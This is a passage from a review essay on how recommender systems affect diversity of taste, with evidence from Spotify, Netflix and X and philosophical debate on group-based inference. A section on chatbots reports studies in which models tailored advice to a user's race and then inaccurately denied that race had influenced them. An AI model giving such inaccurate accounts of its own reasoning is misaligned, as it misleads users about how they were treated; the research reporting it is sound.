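Entropy is 0 for someone who plays only comedy and 0.69 for someone who divides their plays equally between comedy and true crime. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower in the personalised group. Listeners' mixes of categories also differed more from one another, by 5.96% on the researchers' measure.

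The fall in individual diversity is less alarming than it sounds. The personalised shelf attracted many people who would otherwise have played nothing, so the listeners in the two groups were not strictly comparable. These new listeners played only about 1.5 podcasts each, which gave them little chance to show varied tastes. Holtz and colleagues estimated a similar fall among people who would have listened either way, but that estimate relies on predicting who those people were. A podcast can also belong to several categories, so part of the fall may mean only that people chose podcasts with fewer category tags.

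| Trial | What the control group saw | Individual diversity | Collective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer, 2013 (Lee and Hosanagar) | No recommendations | No clear change | Fell |
| Spotify podcasts, 2019 (Holtz and colleagues) | The most popular podcasts in the user's demographic group | Fell | Rose |
| Netflix, 2025 (Aridor and colleagues) | An older version of the personalised recommender | More titles per person | Rose |

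Much of the disagreement about collective diversity probably comes from differences between the control groups. Shoppers who saw no recommendations found products on their own, while the recommendation panels sent similar shoppers to the same products. In Spotify's control group, everyone in a demographic group saw the same ten podcasts, so almost any personalised list would have spread listening more widely. A company can therefore make a recommender look better for diversity by comparing it with a chart rather than with people's own searches.

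Holtz and colleagues suggest that the choice of measure also explains why their results differ from those of Lee and Hosanagar, who looked at how sales were distributed. This can't be the main reason for the difference in collective diversity, because Holtz and colleagues also found that personalisation spread listening more widely when they used a Gini coefficient, which fell from 0.692 to 0.642 for the 1,000 most popular podcasts.

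Findings about individual diversity depend heavily on the measure. The Netflix trial counted titles, while the Spotify trial looked at categories. A Netflix subscriber who goes from two thrillers and a comedy to five thrillers has watched more titles, but the Shannon entropy of their viewing across genres has dropped from 0.64 to 0. Both trials could therefore be right even if personalisation affected people on Netflix and Spotify in the same way.

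The algorithm's age is probably also a factor. The retailer used standard open-source software with its default settings. In the model by Zielnicki and colleagues, matrix factorisation, another older form of collaborative filtering, concentrated viewing almost as much as a popularity chart did, while Netflix's current system spread viewing nearly as widely as random recommendations did. So the retailer's panels may well have concentrated purchases in 2013, but the best current systems may do this much less. That may not be true of a smaller company's system, because the company may have neither Netflix's software nor enough data to recognise who would like its less popular products.

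### Whether the effects last

To find out whether a recommender has entrenched tastes, researchers need to know what people choose after the recommendations stop.

Holtz and colleagues followed their Spotify users for another two and a half months. During the trial, people with the personalised shelf had also played more podcasts from other parts of the app, and a less varied mix of them, which could have been an early sign of changed tastes. But these differences shrank quickly once the trial ended, and some disappeared. Spotify removed the shelf for a few weeks and then gave everyone the personalised version, so later comparisons between the groups are not very informative. Still, the quick decline suggests that two weeks of suggestions did not lastingly change most people's listening.

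A trial on X points the other way. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active users in the United States to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The feed was either algorithmic or a chronological list of posts from accounts they followed. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, the default, so the trial switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The researchers worked independently of X and so avoided the conflict of interest in the Netflix studies, but they mostly had to rely on participants' own reports that they had used the assigned feed.

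People who switched the algorithm on ended up with somewhat more conservative views than people who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, 25.2% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of the chronological group. An index of views on policies and current events moved by a small amount, 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change detectably. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political views, even though this part of the trial had about three times as many participants.

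Gauthier and colleagues think the difference arises partly from whom people follow. X's algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did. Users who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds. Among participants who let the researchers record their feeds, people who had switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not. Turning off the algorithm does not undo those follows, so Ana could go back to a chronological feed and still see posts from accounts that the algorithm had led her to follow.

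The results are consistent with a lasting effect but don't prove one, because the researchers never switched the algorithm on and then off for the same people. They compared two groups who had chosen different feeds before the trial, and those who had chosen the chronological feed may simply react more strongly to new content. The difference between the groups' results remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and education, but they acknowledge that personality could explain some of it.

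The trial also compared complete feeds, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from peer-group data. The algorithm moved average opinion in one direction, which is different from strengthening each person's existing tastes. But the change appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, who may already have been more receptive to conservative posts, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

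The trial makes an earlier finding less reassuring. During the 2020 US election, researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. But if an algorithmic feed's influence lasts after people stop using it, switching it off could have no effect even if the feed had changed their views years before.

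Effects can also last because the platform uses data from an intervention in later recommendations. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night use. For a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to get some rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and people kept using the platform more for weeks after the boost ended. The researchers conclude that the recommender's estimate of how much some users liked celebrity videos had been too low. Those users' reactions to the sleep reminders corrected the estimate, so the system kept showing them related videos. On this explanation, the campaign changed the platform's estimate of people's tastes rather than the tastes themselves, a difference that the usage figures alone would not reveal.

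The effects in the Netflix trial were stable or growing throughout, but 60 days is short compared with the two years over which simulated users' choices became less varied. Many subscribers had also used a personalised service long before the trial began, so any entrenchment might already have happened in both groups. A stronger test would give some randomly chosen newcomers unpersonalised recommendations for several years, then put everyone on the same feed and compare the two groups' choices. Platforms could probably do this, since Spotify has kept some users out of its home-page experiments for long periods. But if Zielnicki and colleagues are right that a popularity chart would reduce engagement by 12%, a company running this test would lose a lot of viewing in the comparison group.

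## Usage records, audits and users' own accounts

Randomised trials on working platforms are usually short, and the company holds the data in most of them. Researchers can also study recommenders without changing them, for example by analysing records of what people played or by comparing a feed with what its users say they want. These methods can cover many years and address questions that a company has little reason to ask, but they make it much harder to tell what the recommender caused.

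### Music people chose and music chosen for them

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million people in July 2019. It focused on paying subscribers because the free version limits what people can choose. It classed listening as "organic" if the user had searched for the music or played it from a collection or a user-made playlist, and "programmed" if Spotify had picked the songs.

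To measure variety, the researchers gave each song a vector of 40 numbers, so that songs that often appear in the same playlists have similar vectors. A listener's score is the average similarity between each song she plays and the mean vector of all her plays. A lower score means more varied listening. If Ana divides her plays equally between two Beatles songs whose vectors are 20 degrees apart, her score is 0.98. If she switches to a funk song and a Gregorian chant whose vectors are at right angles, it falls to 0.71. Her Gini coefficient would be the same in both cases.

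For the vast majority of Spotify subscribers, the music Spotify selected was less varied than the music they chose themselves. The gap was smaller among people over 45 than among those aged 18 to 24, because the older listeners chose a narrower range for themselves and heard a wider range from Spotify.

Anderson and colleagues also compared subscribers whose listening had become more varied over the previous year with those whose listening had become less varied. By July 2019, the first group was playing relatively more music from their own playlists and relatively less from radio stations, editors' playlists and charts. The researchers conclude that people broaden their listening by moving away from algorithms.

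Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves that recommendations narrow anyone's taste. Ana may turn to Spotify's radio when she wants more of the same and search for music herself when she wants something new. Her programmed listening would then be narrow because of what she uses it for. If she started searching more often, her overall listening would become more varied even if her tastes stayed the same.

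Broad tastes could also lead people to use recommendations less, and the same study provides some evidence for this. In a one-week trial with 540,000 users of Spotify's free version, the researchers randomly varied how songs were ranked in playlists for particular decades. People with narrow tastes played 25.66% more songs when the ranking was based on similarity to their past plays instead of popularity, while people with broad tastes played only 10.03% more. People with broad tastes get less out of this kind of recommendation, so they have more reason to look for music on their own.

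The measure may also exaggerate the gap. The ranking in that trial selected songs by the same vector similarity that the researchers used to measure variety. If Spotify builds its other playlists in a similar way, their songs will be close together on this measure almost by definition.

Still, recommendations could plausibly cause narrower listening, since the randomised podcast trial by Holtz and colleagues found that personalised suggestions narrowed what individuals listened to. But "programmed" listening on Spotify also includes playlists compiled by human editors, which may have different effects. *Follow the guides* (2021) examined a year of listening by about 9,000 users of a streaming service and separated algorithmic from editorial recommendations. Each kind was associated with either more varied or less varied listening depending on the type of user, sometimes in opposite directions,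 so an average across all users can hide these differences.

The same study found that French radio stations repeated songs more than most of the users did, but often played more songs by less popular artists. As in the platform trials, how varied the users' listening appears depends on what it is compared with and which kind of variety is measured.

*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) examines whether people's listening becomes more alike when they start using Spotify. Their listening does overlap more, because they listen to more music and larger collections overlap more even by chance. If Ana and Ben each pick 10 artists at random from 1,000, they will have 0.1 artists in common on average, but if they each pick 100, they will have 10 in common. After adjusting for the larger selection, the study found that Spotify made people's listening less alike,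 especially among heavy users. This is evidence against homogenisation by the service as a whole, but weaker evidence about its recommendations, since users can also search a huge catalogue.

Variety was also linked to paying. Among the most active users of the free version, those with the broadest tastes became paying subscribers at a rate 38 percentage points above the overall average, compared with 3 points for those with the narrowest. Anderson and colleagues note that keen music lovers may simply be more likely both to listen broadly and to pay. But if variety does keep people subscribed, a company that judges its recommender by the next few plays could be harming its own long-term interests.

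### The effort of showing that one's tastes have changed

Someone who plays only jazz has little to complain about if the system responds as soon as she tries something else, because her listening is narrow but not entrenched. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, tried to measure how hard it is to get Amazon's book recommender to recognise a change of taste. The measure, Barrier-to-Exit, comes from a 2019 paper by Rakova and Chowdhury.

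The calculation starts with a score for each user's interest in a category during each period:

interest in a category = Σ (rating of each book × how well the book fits the category)

The user's recent scores then set two thresholds, at two standard deviations above and below their average. A preference has changed when the score goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one. Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores in between.

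Suppose Ana's thresholds for thrillers stay at 10 and 2, and her scores over five periods are 11, 8, 6, 4 and 1. Her barrier is 8 + 6 + 4 = 18. If her scores had been 11, 6 and 1, it would have been only 6. The idea is that a user who has to provide more ratings before her score falls below the lower threshold has to work harder to show that she has lost interest.

Rystrøm applied this to public Amazon reviews from 1998 to 2018. The dataset had about 51 million ratings by 15 million people, but only about 50,000 of them had rated enough books and changed their preferences in the required way. After adjusting for how many ratings people gave and for differences between users and between categories, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the 20 years.

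This is weak evidence that Amazon made tastes harder to change. The data contain ratings but not the recommendations people saw, and Amazon probably learns more from browsing and purchases than from ratings. The sample consists of unusually active reviewers, few of them from the early years. Rystrøm acknowledges these problems and says the study found no "smoking gun".

More basically, the measure can't distinguish a recommender that keeps suggesting the same kind of book from a reader whose interest fades slowly. Ana's score of 18 would be the same if Amazon had stopped recommending thrillers after her first lukewarm review. The barrier adds up ratings, so it would also rise if reviewers became more generous over the years. The study has no comparison group of readers without a recommender, so it can't rule out either explanation.

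Rystrøm also cites a 2014 study of MovieLens by Nguyen and others, which compares users who followed the site's recommendations with users who did not. The films MovieLens showed people became slightly less varied over time, but the narrowing was smaller among those who followed the recommendations. If recommendations were the main cause of the narrowing, we would expect the opposite, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

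A more direct test would use fake accounts, a method that Rystrøm suggests for future work. Researchers could use an account to buy only thrillers for a year, switch to gardening books on a chosen day and measure how long the system keeps recommending thrillers. The result would not depend on how quickly a real person's tastes change. But the test could not show whether slow responses entrench real people's tastes, since a fake account has none.

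### Posts people engage with and posts they want

Even a recommender that responds immediately may be responding to the wrong signal. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to be shown tweets like it.

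Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in any order. Comparing Twitter's personalised feed with the most recent tweets from the accounts a user follows helps to separate Twitter's choices from the user's own. Tweets in the personalised feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. After reading the personalised feed's political tweets, people felt somewhat worse about the other side.

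Overall, users rated the personalised selection slightly higher than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological selection's. Twitter's own trials had found that people spent more time on the site with the personalised feed, so at least for politics, time spent did not match what users said they wanted.

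Twitter's system may still have predicted replies and retweets well. If so, finding users more like Ana would only have made it better at predicting which tweets would provoke her.

The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers. The resulting top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they want could therefore entrench their political views.

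The re-ranking had a very limited choice of tweets, since Twitter's engagement system had already picked about half of them. People might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise. Survey answers may also partly reflect what people think they ought to want, so neither clicks nor survey answers are an unbiased record of preferences. This bias matters less when comparing the feeds, since people judged tweets from both in the same survey.

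Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, collected X feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label posts by which of 19 basic values they expressed, such as caring or tradition, and compared these labels with how participants ranked their own values. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. This correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

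Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats' replies went slightly more often to posts that didn't. X's published code has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Ana argues with a post, the system may treat her reply as strong evidence that she wants similar posts, and show her more of them.

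The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies with usable labels from 149 people, and fewer than 70 of the 961 were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. A mismatch in values also doesn't show that people disliked the posts. Someone who cares about nature may want to read about a company that is destroying it, even if the company's post expresses none of her values.

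### Chatbots that guess who is asking

People also ask chatbots for recommendations. A language model has learned from many people's writing which tastes tend to go with which groups, though it has no table of ratings in which to look up Ana's neighbours. If Ana's wording hints at her age or race, the model can use that hint much as a demographic filter uses a sign-up form, but Ana may not know she has revealed this information.

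In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested this on seven models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini. They generated about 120,000 requests for advice on American universities and on neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, some hinted at it through dialect or things associated with a racial group, and others gave no clue. The researchers looked up the racial make-up of each recommended place.

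Stating a user's race changed the recommendations a lot, except when the user was White. Mentioning things associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, while dialect alone had little. Requests with no clue to race got roughly the same answers as requests from White users. Removing identity from a request therefore doesn't make the result neutral, and users who aren't White may have to reveal more to get advice that suits them.

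The researchers also asked each chatbot whether race had influenced its recommendations. When GPT-4o had no clue to the user's race, it suggested universities where 9.4% of people were Black on average. For Black users, the figure was 28.3% when it acknowledged that race had played a part and 11.1% when it denied this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's neighbourhood suggestions followed the same pattern, at 12.5% with no clue to race, 36.5% when it acknowledged race's influence and 17.1% when it denied it. The denials were therefore inaccurate on average, but they mostly came when race had made a fairly small difference. When race was only implied, models acknowledged its influence at most 7.7% of the time.

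A chatbot's account of its own reasons is therefore unreliable evidence. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) reports a similar gap. When researchers asked models directly what they knew about a user, the error rate was only 1% to 5%. When the models used their inferences about the user to carry out a task, 42% of those inferences went beyond the evidence. A chatbot may give a reassuringly cautious answer when you ask what it assumes about you, then assume more when it carries out a task.

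Researchers disagree about how much identity matters in ordinary use. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* that signs of race, gender and age in people's writing consistently influenced the models' answers about medicine, law, politics, benefits and salaries. They called the models "extremely sensitive" to these signs.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, repeated much of this work on three newer or similar open models and measured how large the differences were. They placed questions after real conversations whose writers had reported their own age, gender, ethnicity and other traits. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the most distant groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommended salaries could differ by as much as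 $20,000 between individual conversations. Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, was also poor at guessing writers' traits from their conversations. For five of seven traits, it did no better than always guessing the most common group would have done.

The topic of the earlier conversation, such as travel or a job search, predicted the advice better than the user's traits, such as gender, did. This is only partly reassuring, because topics can stand in for gender just as film ratings can. A chatbot that recommends a different salary because someone asked about a holiday is also making an error that can harm people in any group.

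Tests that use only one type of hint about who the user is can also mislead. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests to three models, including GPT-5.2. They indicated race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement, then measured how each hint changed the answers. The changes for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the type of hint was the same, but changes for the same group had a correlation of only about 0.66 across different types of hint. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some hints appeared to favour Black users and others to disadvantage them, so an audit based on names alone could have reached the opposite conclusion from one based on dialect.

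Those studies asked for advice on matters where race and gender should make no difference, but taste in films does vary between groups. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave five small open models invented conversations that ended with a request for five films. Each of the user's five turns contained a hint about the user, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or a playground game. All five models changed their recommendations when the hints suggested that the user was Black or a child, but none did when the hints suggested that the user was White.

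These effects look stronger than those Neplenbroek and colleagues found, probably in part because real conversations rarely contain a hint in every turn. The effect of one hint also depended on the others. On Llama, replacing hints that the user was White with hints that the user was Black raised the share of films stereotypically associated with race by 26 percentage points when the other hints suggested a woman, but by only 10 when they suggested a man. Telling a model to ignore demographics sometimes made the stereotyping worse. Suppressing the model's internal signal for demographics worked at least as well as the instruction, though on some models it could not remove one trait's influence without affecting another's.

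Whether the film suggestions are a fault depends on what the user wanted. Someone planning a children's party is probably glad to get children's films. But a Black user who wanted the same thrillers as everyone else would have no way of knowing that her passing remark about Kwanzaa had changed the list.

### What users think the system knows

Users of film and video platforms have long suspected that recommenders sort them by identity. The Black subscribers who complained about Netflix in 2018 had noticed that its suggestions often featured several Black characters. Brown thinks Netflix did not intend this.

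If he is right, the subscribers could have noticed a real pattern but misjudged its cause, since viewing histories alone could have produced it without any record of race. To tell whether race played any further part, we would need to compare people of different races with the same viewing history. Subscribers could not do this because each could see only their own screen.

Brown cites several studies, including Karizat and others (2021) on TikTok, which found that people develop their own, often inaccurate, theories of how a feed works. He also describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". House learned something important about herself, which counts in favour of recommendations based on similar people. But this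 doesn't show that the systems had detected her sexuality, since, as Brown points out, someone might get such suggestions simply because of where they live. A user who assumes the suggestions are based on her own behaviour could draw the wrong conclusion about herself.

Epstein and colleagues asked people on X which values they thought its algorithm promoted, and compared the answers with measurements. Democrats saw a poorer fit with their own values than Republicans did with theirs. This difference was real, but both groups overestimated the fit. The correlation between people's own values and those they thought X promoted was 0.03 for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans, while the measured correlations were −0.23 and −0.04.

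Milli and colleagues cite a survey by Rathje and others in which American adults said that social media platforms promote negative and hostile content but should not. This is a judgement about what a feed shows, not about what a company infers about its users. Someone could object to angry posts but be happy for a company to infer her politics or age, and a Netflix subscriber may enjoy every film the service suggests and still object to being sorted by race.

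Chatbots are easier for users to check than feeds. Someone who suspects that a remark about her background changed a chatbot's list of films can ask again in a new conversation without the remark. She would need to do this many times, because small changes in topic or wording can also alter the answer. A Netflix subscriber can't rewatch the same films as a person of another race or from another neighbourhood, so she has to rely on the company to tell her which of these affected her recommendations.

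## Arguments over judging a person's aims by their group

A Netflix subscriber who enjoys every film the service suggests can still object to how the company chose them. Her complaint can't be that the guesses were wrong. It has to be that the company presumed what she wanted from what other people wanted. Applied to Ana, the argument runs:

1. The company concludes that Ana wants a film because people it treats as similar to her wanted it.
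2. Drawing a conclusion about Ana in this way fails to respect her as someone who decides for herself what to want.
3. This kind of disrespect wrongs a person even if the conclusion is true.
4. So the company wrongs Ana, even when its guess is accurate.

Premise 1 is roughly right, although the neighbour formula picks Ben and Cem because their ratings match Ana's, so her own choices also play a part. Premise 3 is plausible. *Differences that make a difference* describes a well-qualified young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children and asks an employer not to judge her by her group. If the employer rejects her because other women often leave, the fact that she later changed her mind about having children would be a poor defence.

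Most of the disagreement is about premise 2. Philosophers have defended similar claims in three main ways, mostly with policing, hiring and racism in mind rather than films.

### Being treated as an individual

In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) discusses the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of treating someone as an individual. By this definition, you do so if and only if your treatment of them takes account of all relevant information reasonably available to you, statistical or not.

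Some of Deezer's newcomers did nothing on their first day, so the company had only their age and country to go on. Under this definition, using those facts would treat them as individuals, because nothing better was available. Once a newcomer had played fifty songs, the company would fail to treat her as an individual if it ignored the songs, or if it ignored her age when that still helped to predict her taste. The definition therefore does not support a ban on group data. It could even favour a company that collects more data about Ana, depending on what counts as "reasonably available".

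Beeghly thinks the definition misses some clear wrongs. A man raised in a sect that hid all outside information from him might see a gay rights protest from a bus and think the protesters are degenerates. He may have used all the information reasonably available to him, but he still wrongs them. The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson objects instead that the definition treats a particular way of mistreating people as a breach of a general duty to be careful with evidence. A weather forecaster who ignores a barometer also breaches that duty, without disrespecting anybody.

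Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, bases the duty on autonomy. People are individuals in the sense that matters morally because they have wills of their own and partly make themselves who they are. Judging someone while ignoring the choices that shaped her is like judging a work of art while ignoring what the artist did to the raw materials. Eidelson draws two conditions from this idea, which Beeghly quotes. We must give reasonable weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of how a person has exercised her autonomy. And when we judge what she will choose, we must not disparage her capacity to make the choice.

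Neither condition rules out using statistics. For Eidelson, an inference from race fails to respect someone's individuality only when it takes the place of other relevant information that reflects her own choices. A demographic filter that predicts the same rating for every woman under 25 ignores such information, because it disregards what each has watched. The neighbour formula does much better, because its prediction for Ana changes when her ratings do.

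But much of what a platform records is hardly a choice. When Brown's viewer paused on a video because her husband was talking, she did not shape her character. If she also follows a vegetarian cooking channel because she has given up meat, that one act is better evidence of who she is trying to be than many such pauses. A system that weights events by how well they predict the next click may still give the pauses more weight.

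A person's own past can therefore mislead in the same way as a group average. Eidelson gives the example of an employer who rejects a job applicant for an old criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation. The vegetarian who keeps getting steakhouse recommendations is a trivial version of the same case. Neither complaint involves other people's behaviour, so a company that used only Ana's record would still face this objection.

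Respecting people as individuals can require using data about their groups. Eidelson points out that university teachers respond more readily to white men who approach them for mentoring. An admissions committee that ignores race will therefore overestimate the initiative of white men with mentors and underestimate that of other applicants. Similarly, a feed that ignores age could wrongly count older users' slower reading as a sign of enthusiasm.

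Another, more sweeping reply to premise 2 is that all prediction generalises. Beeghly cites several writers who give this reply, including Michael Levin, who holds that people "are and must always be judged by the classes to which they belong". In one of Beeghly's own examples, a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a shop looks for someone in a uniform, expecting that person to help. The child judges a stranger by apparent group membership and does nothing wrong. Predictions from Ana's own record generalise too. If she has loved ten slasher films, we expect her to love an eleventh because we know from watching people that tastes usually persist.

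This reply refutes the claim that generalising about someone is always wrong, but it doesn't show that every generalisation is acceptable. The lost child's innocence doesn't excuse the employer. Beeghly similarly concludes that failing to treat people as individuals can be part of what is wrong with some stereotyping, but can't explain all of it.

### Whether behavioural groups are different

Suppose young women in Ana's country gave a film an average rating of 4.25, the same rating that the neighbour formula predicts for her from Ben's and Cem's ratings. Predicting Ana's rating from the group average would then be exactly as accurate as using the formula. If one prediction is still more objectionable, it must be because of the evidence used to make it.

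In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen judge group evidence by whether it tracks a person's agency, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause her to act. A father in an emergency room grabs the first person he sees in a white coat. His guess is statistical, but it rests on a sensible explanation, since being a doctor leads people both to wear white coats and to help sick children. By contrast, an admissions officer who discards Muhammad's application because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate ignores Muhammad's agency, because membership of the group doesn't explain how he will act.

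By this test, behavioural groups usually do better than demographic ones. Ana and Ben gave similar ratings because of what each likes, and those tastes will also affect how they respond to the next film. Ana's age and sex don't explain her taste as directly, even if they predict it well.

The important question is whether evidence reflects a person's own aims, and the labels "behavioural" and "demographic" are only a rough guide to the answer. Ana and Ben might have similar records mainly because the service showed them both the same dramas, in which case their agreement partly reflects the company's earlier choices. Behaviour can also stand in for a demographic trait, as when vectors built from ratings partly separate women from men. And some demographic memberships do express a choice, such as belonging to a religion one joined as an adult.

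Munch and Knudsen add that people sometimes act as members of a group, and that it can then be a mistake to treat them only as individuals. In one of their cases, a college that teaches collaboratively asks people to apply in pairs, but the admissions officer scores each applicant separately and ignores the letter the pair wrote together. A film service makes a comparable mistake if it treats the comedies that Ana and her sister choose together every Friday as Ana's individual taste.

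### The power to choose otherwise

Another defence of premise 2 appeals to freedom. Ana could always turn out to differ from the people she resembles, and on this view a company that uses their behaviour to predict what she wants overlooks her power to differ.

Jorgensen's *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* examines how courts and police use actuarial inference, the kind of reasoning that Brown finds in recommenders. Actuarial inference treats the share of a group that has a trait as the probability that any one member has it. If 70% of listeners aged 18 to 24 like rap, a music service using this method would assign a 70% probability that a new listener of that age likes it, without using any information about what she has done.

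Critics say that courts that reason like this about guilt or sentencing make it a "crime to belong to a reference class". Jorgensen quotes the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who argues that respect for a defendant's autonomy forbids calling him dangerous until his own criminal conduct shows that he is. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, worries that risk scores may treat offenders as predestined to commit crime because of facts such as financial stress or parental neglect.

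We can predict a person's choice without denying that they are free to make it. A friend who expects Ana to order coffee because she always does is not treating her as a machine. Even Duff allows that an observer might think a particular person very likely to offend. Beeghly distinguishes two people who expect a woman at a party to pick up a baby. One thinks that biology compels women to love babies, while the other thinks only that women often do, which leaves her free to ignore the baby. A ranking score that gives Ana a 30% chance of liking a post is like the second expectation.

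Jorgensen also doubts that prediction alone is disrespectful, and focuses on how people use it. To justify harming someone, we need resilient confidence, meaning that new information is unlikely to push it below the level we require. Confidence based only on group statistics is seldom resilient. A music service might estimate an 80% chance that a new user likes rap, then lower it to 50% after she skips two songs. This is harmless because the skips improve the next suggestion, but a judge who detains someone on such evidence may do serious harm before anything corrects the mistake.

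Jorgensen's own account defines the right to be treated as an individual as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of law, and doesn't rest on the power to choose otherwise. Some people's wrongdoing doesn't weaken other people's claims against extra burdens, even within the same group. The criminal law may therefore use a predictor only if people can control it, they know that officials use it, and any extra burdens they can't avoid are outweighed by benefits to those same people.

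Jorgensen wrote these conditions for the criminal law, where the state can lock people up, so a film service doesn't have to meet them, but they can still help identify what might be wrong with one. Ana controls her ratings but not her age. She usually doesn't know which facts about her mattered, so most feeds would fail the transparency condition. The condition about burdens is easier to satisfy, because the company gives the recommendation to the same person whose taste it predicts.

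Officials sometimes defend secrecy by saying that people would game the system. Jorgensen replies that gaming is a problem only if people can easily change the predictor without changing what it is supposed to measure. This defence is especially weak when applied to someone choosing films. If Ana stops opening gossip videos to get fewer of them, she has told the company something true about what she wants from her feed. Secrecy makes more sense as protection against spammers.

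Banning the use of group data such as age and country, even out of respect for users, would also have given some Deezer newcomers worse suggestions. For those who had done nothing on their first day, suggestions based on age and country were about twice as accurate as a popularity chart was for newcomers in general. But the benefit is uneven, and a high average does little for people with rare combinations of taste, whom some models cannot serve at all. Jorgensen's point that gains to some people don't cancel burdens on others applies to them if they are worse off than they would be with a realistic alternative.

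The legal literature contains another reason to care about a person's own conduct. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, describes a concert at which 99% of the audience didn't pay. If a court convicted you on that figure alone, your decision to buy a ticket would have made no difference to the verdict. A recommender has the same fault to the extent that it ignores what Ana does. The model based on neighbouring items that Curmei and colleagues audited came close to this, since users' own ratings could do little to reduce its tendency to recommend highly rated films. Users' complaint that their choices don't count is much stronger against that model than against one that responds quickly to those choices.

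### Beliefs that wrong their subject

Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, argues that a belief can itself wrong someone, whereas the objections so far have mostly concerned how people reason or act. Her main example is Spencer, a waiter who believes that a Black diner in his section will tip worse than the white diners. He cites studies that found lower average tips among Black diners in the United States, and says he bears nobody any ill will. Basu wants to explain how Spencer could wrong the diner even if his evidence is good and he treats her no differently.

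Basu gives the case of a security guard who believes that a customer, Jada, has stolen the purse she is carrying. He does nothing, because he hates the shop and doesn't care if it loses money. Basu thinks his belief still wrongs Jada, since we care what people believe of us as well as how they act. She also argues that you can wrong people who never find out, for example by secretly cheating on a partner. But cheating is an action, so the comparison doesn't show that a belief alone can wrong someone.

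Basu assumes that Spencer commits a wrong, and acknowledges that anyone who rejects this assumption will find no puzzle in the case. Her argument therefore can't persuade someone who sees nothing wrong with accurate group-based guesses. Spencer's evidence also supports less than he believes. Suppose 60% of one group of diners and 40% of another leave a small tip. If Spencer expects a small tip from everyone in the first group, he will be wrong about four in ten of them. The figures justify a degree of confidence that a diner will leave a small tip, but settling on the belief that they will is a further step.

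In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre use degrees of confidence to argue that beliefs do not wrong people. In their example, taken from Basu and Mark Schroeder, a recovering drinker drinks nothing at a party but comes home with someone else's wine on his sleeve. His partner smells it and believes that he is drinking again, which hurts him. Enoch and Spectre then suppose that she forms no such belief, but her confidence that he is drinking again rises from 10% to 80%. He would probably still be hurt. But the smell of wine is evidence, and it would be strange if morality required her to ignore it. They conclude that any wrong lies in something closely related to the belief, such as failing to hear his explanation first.

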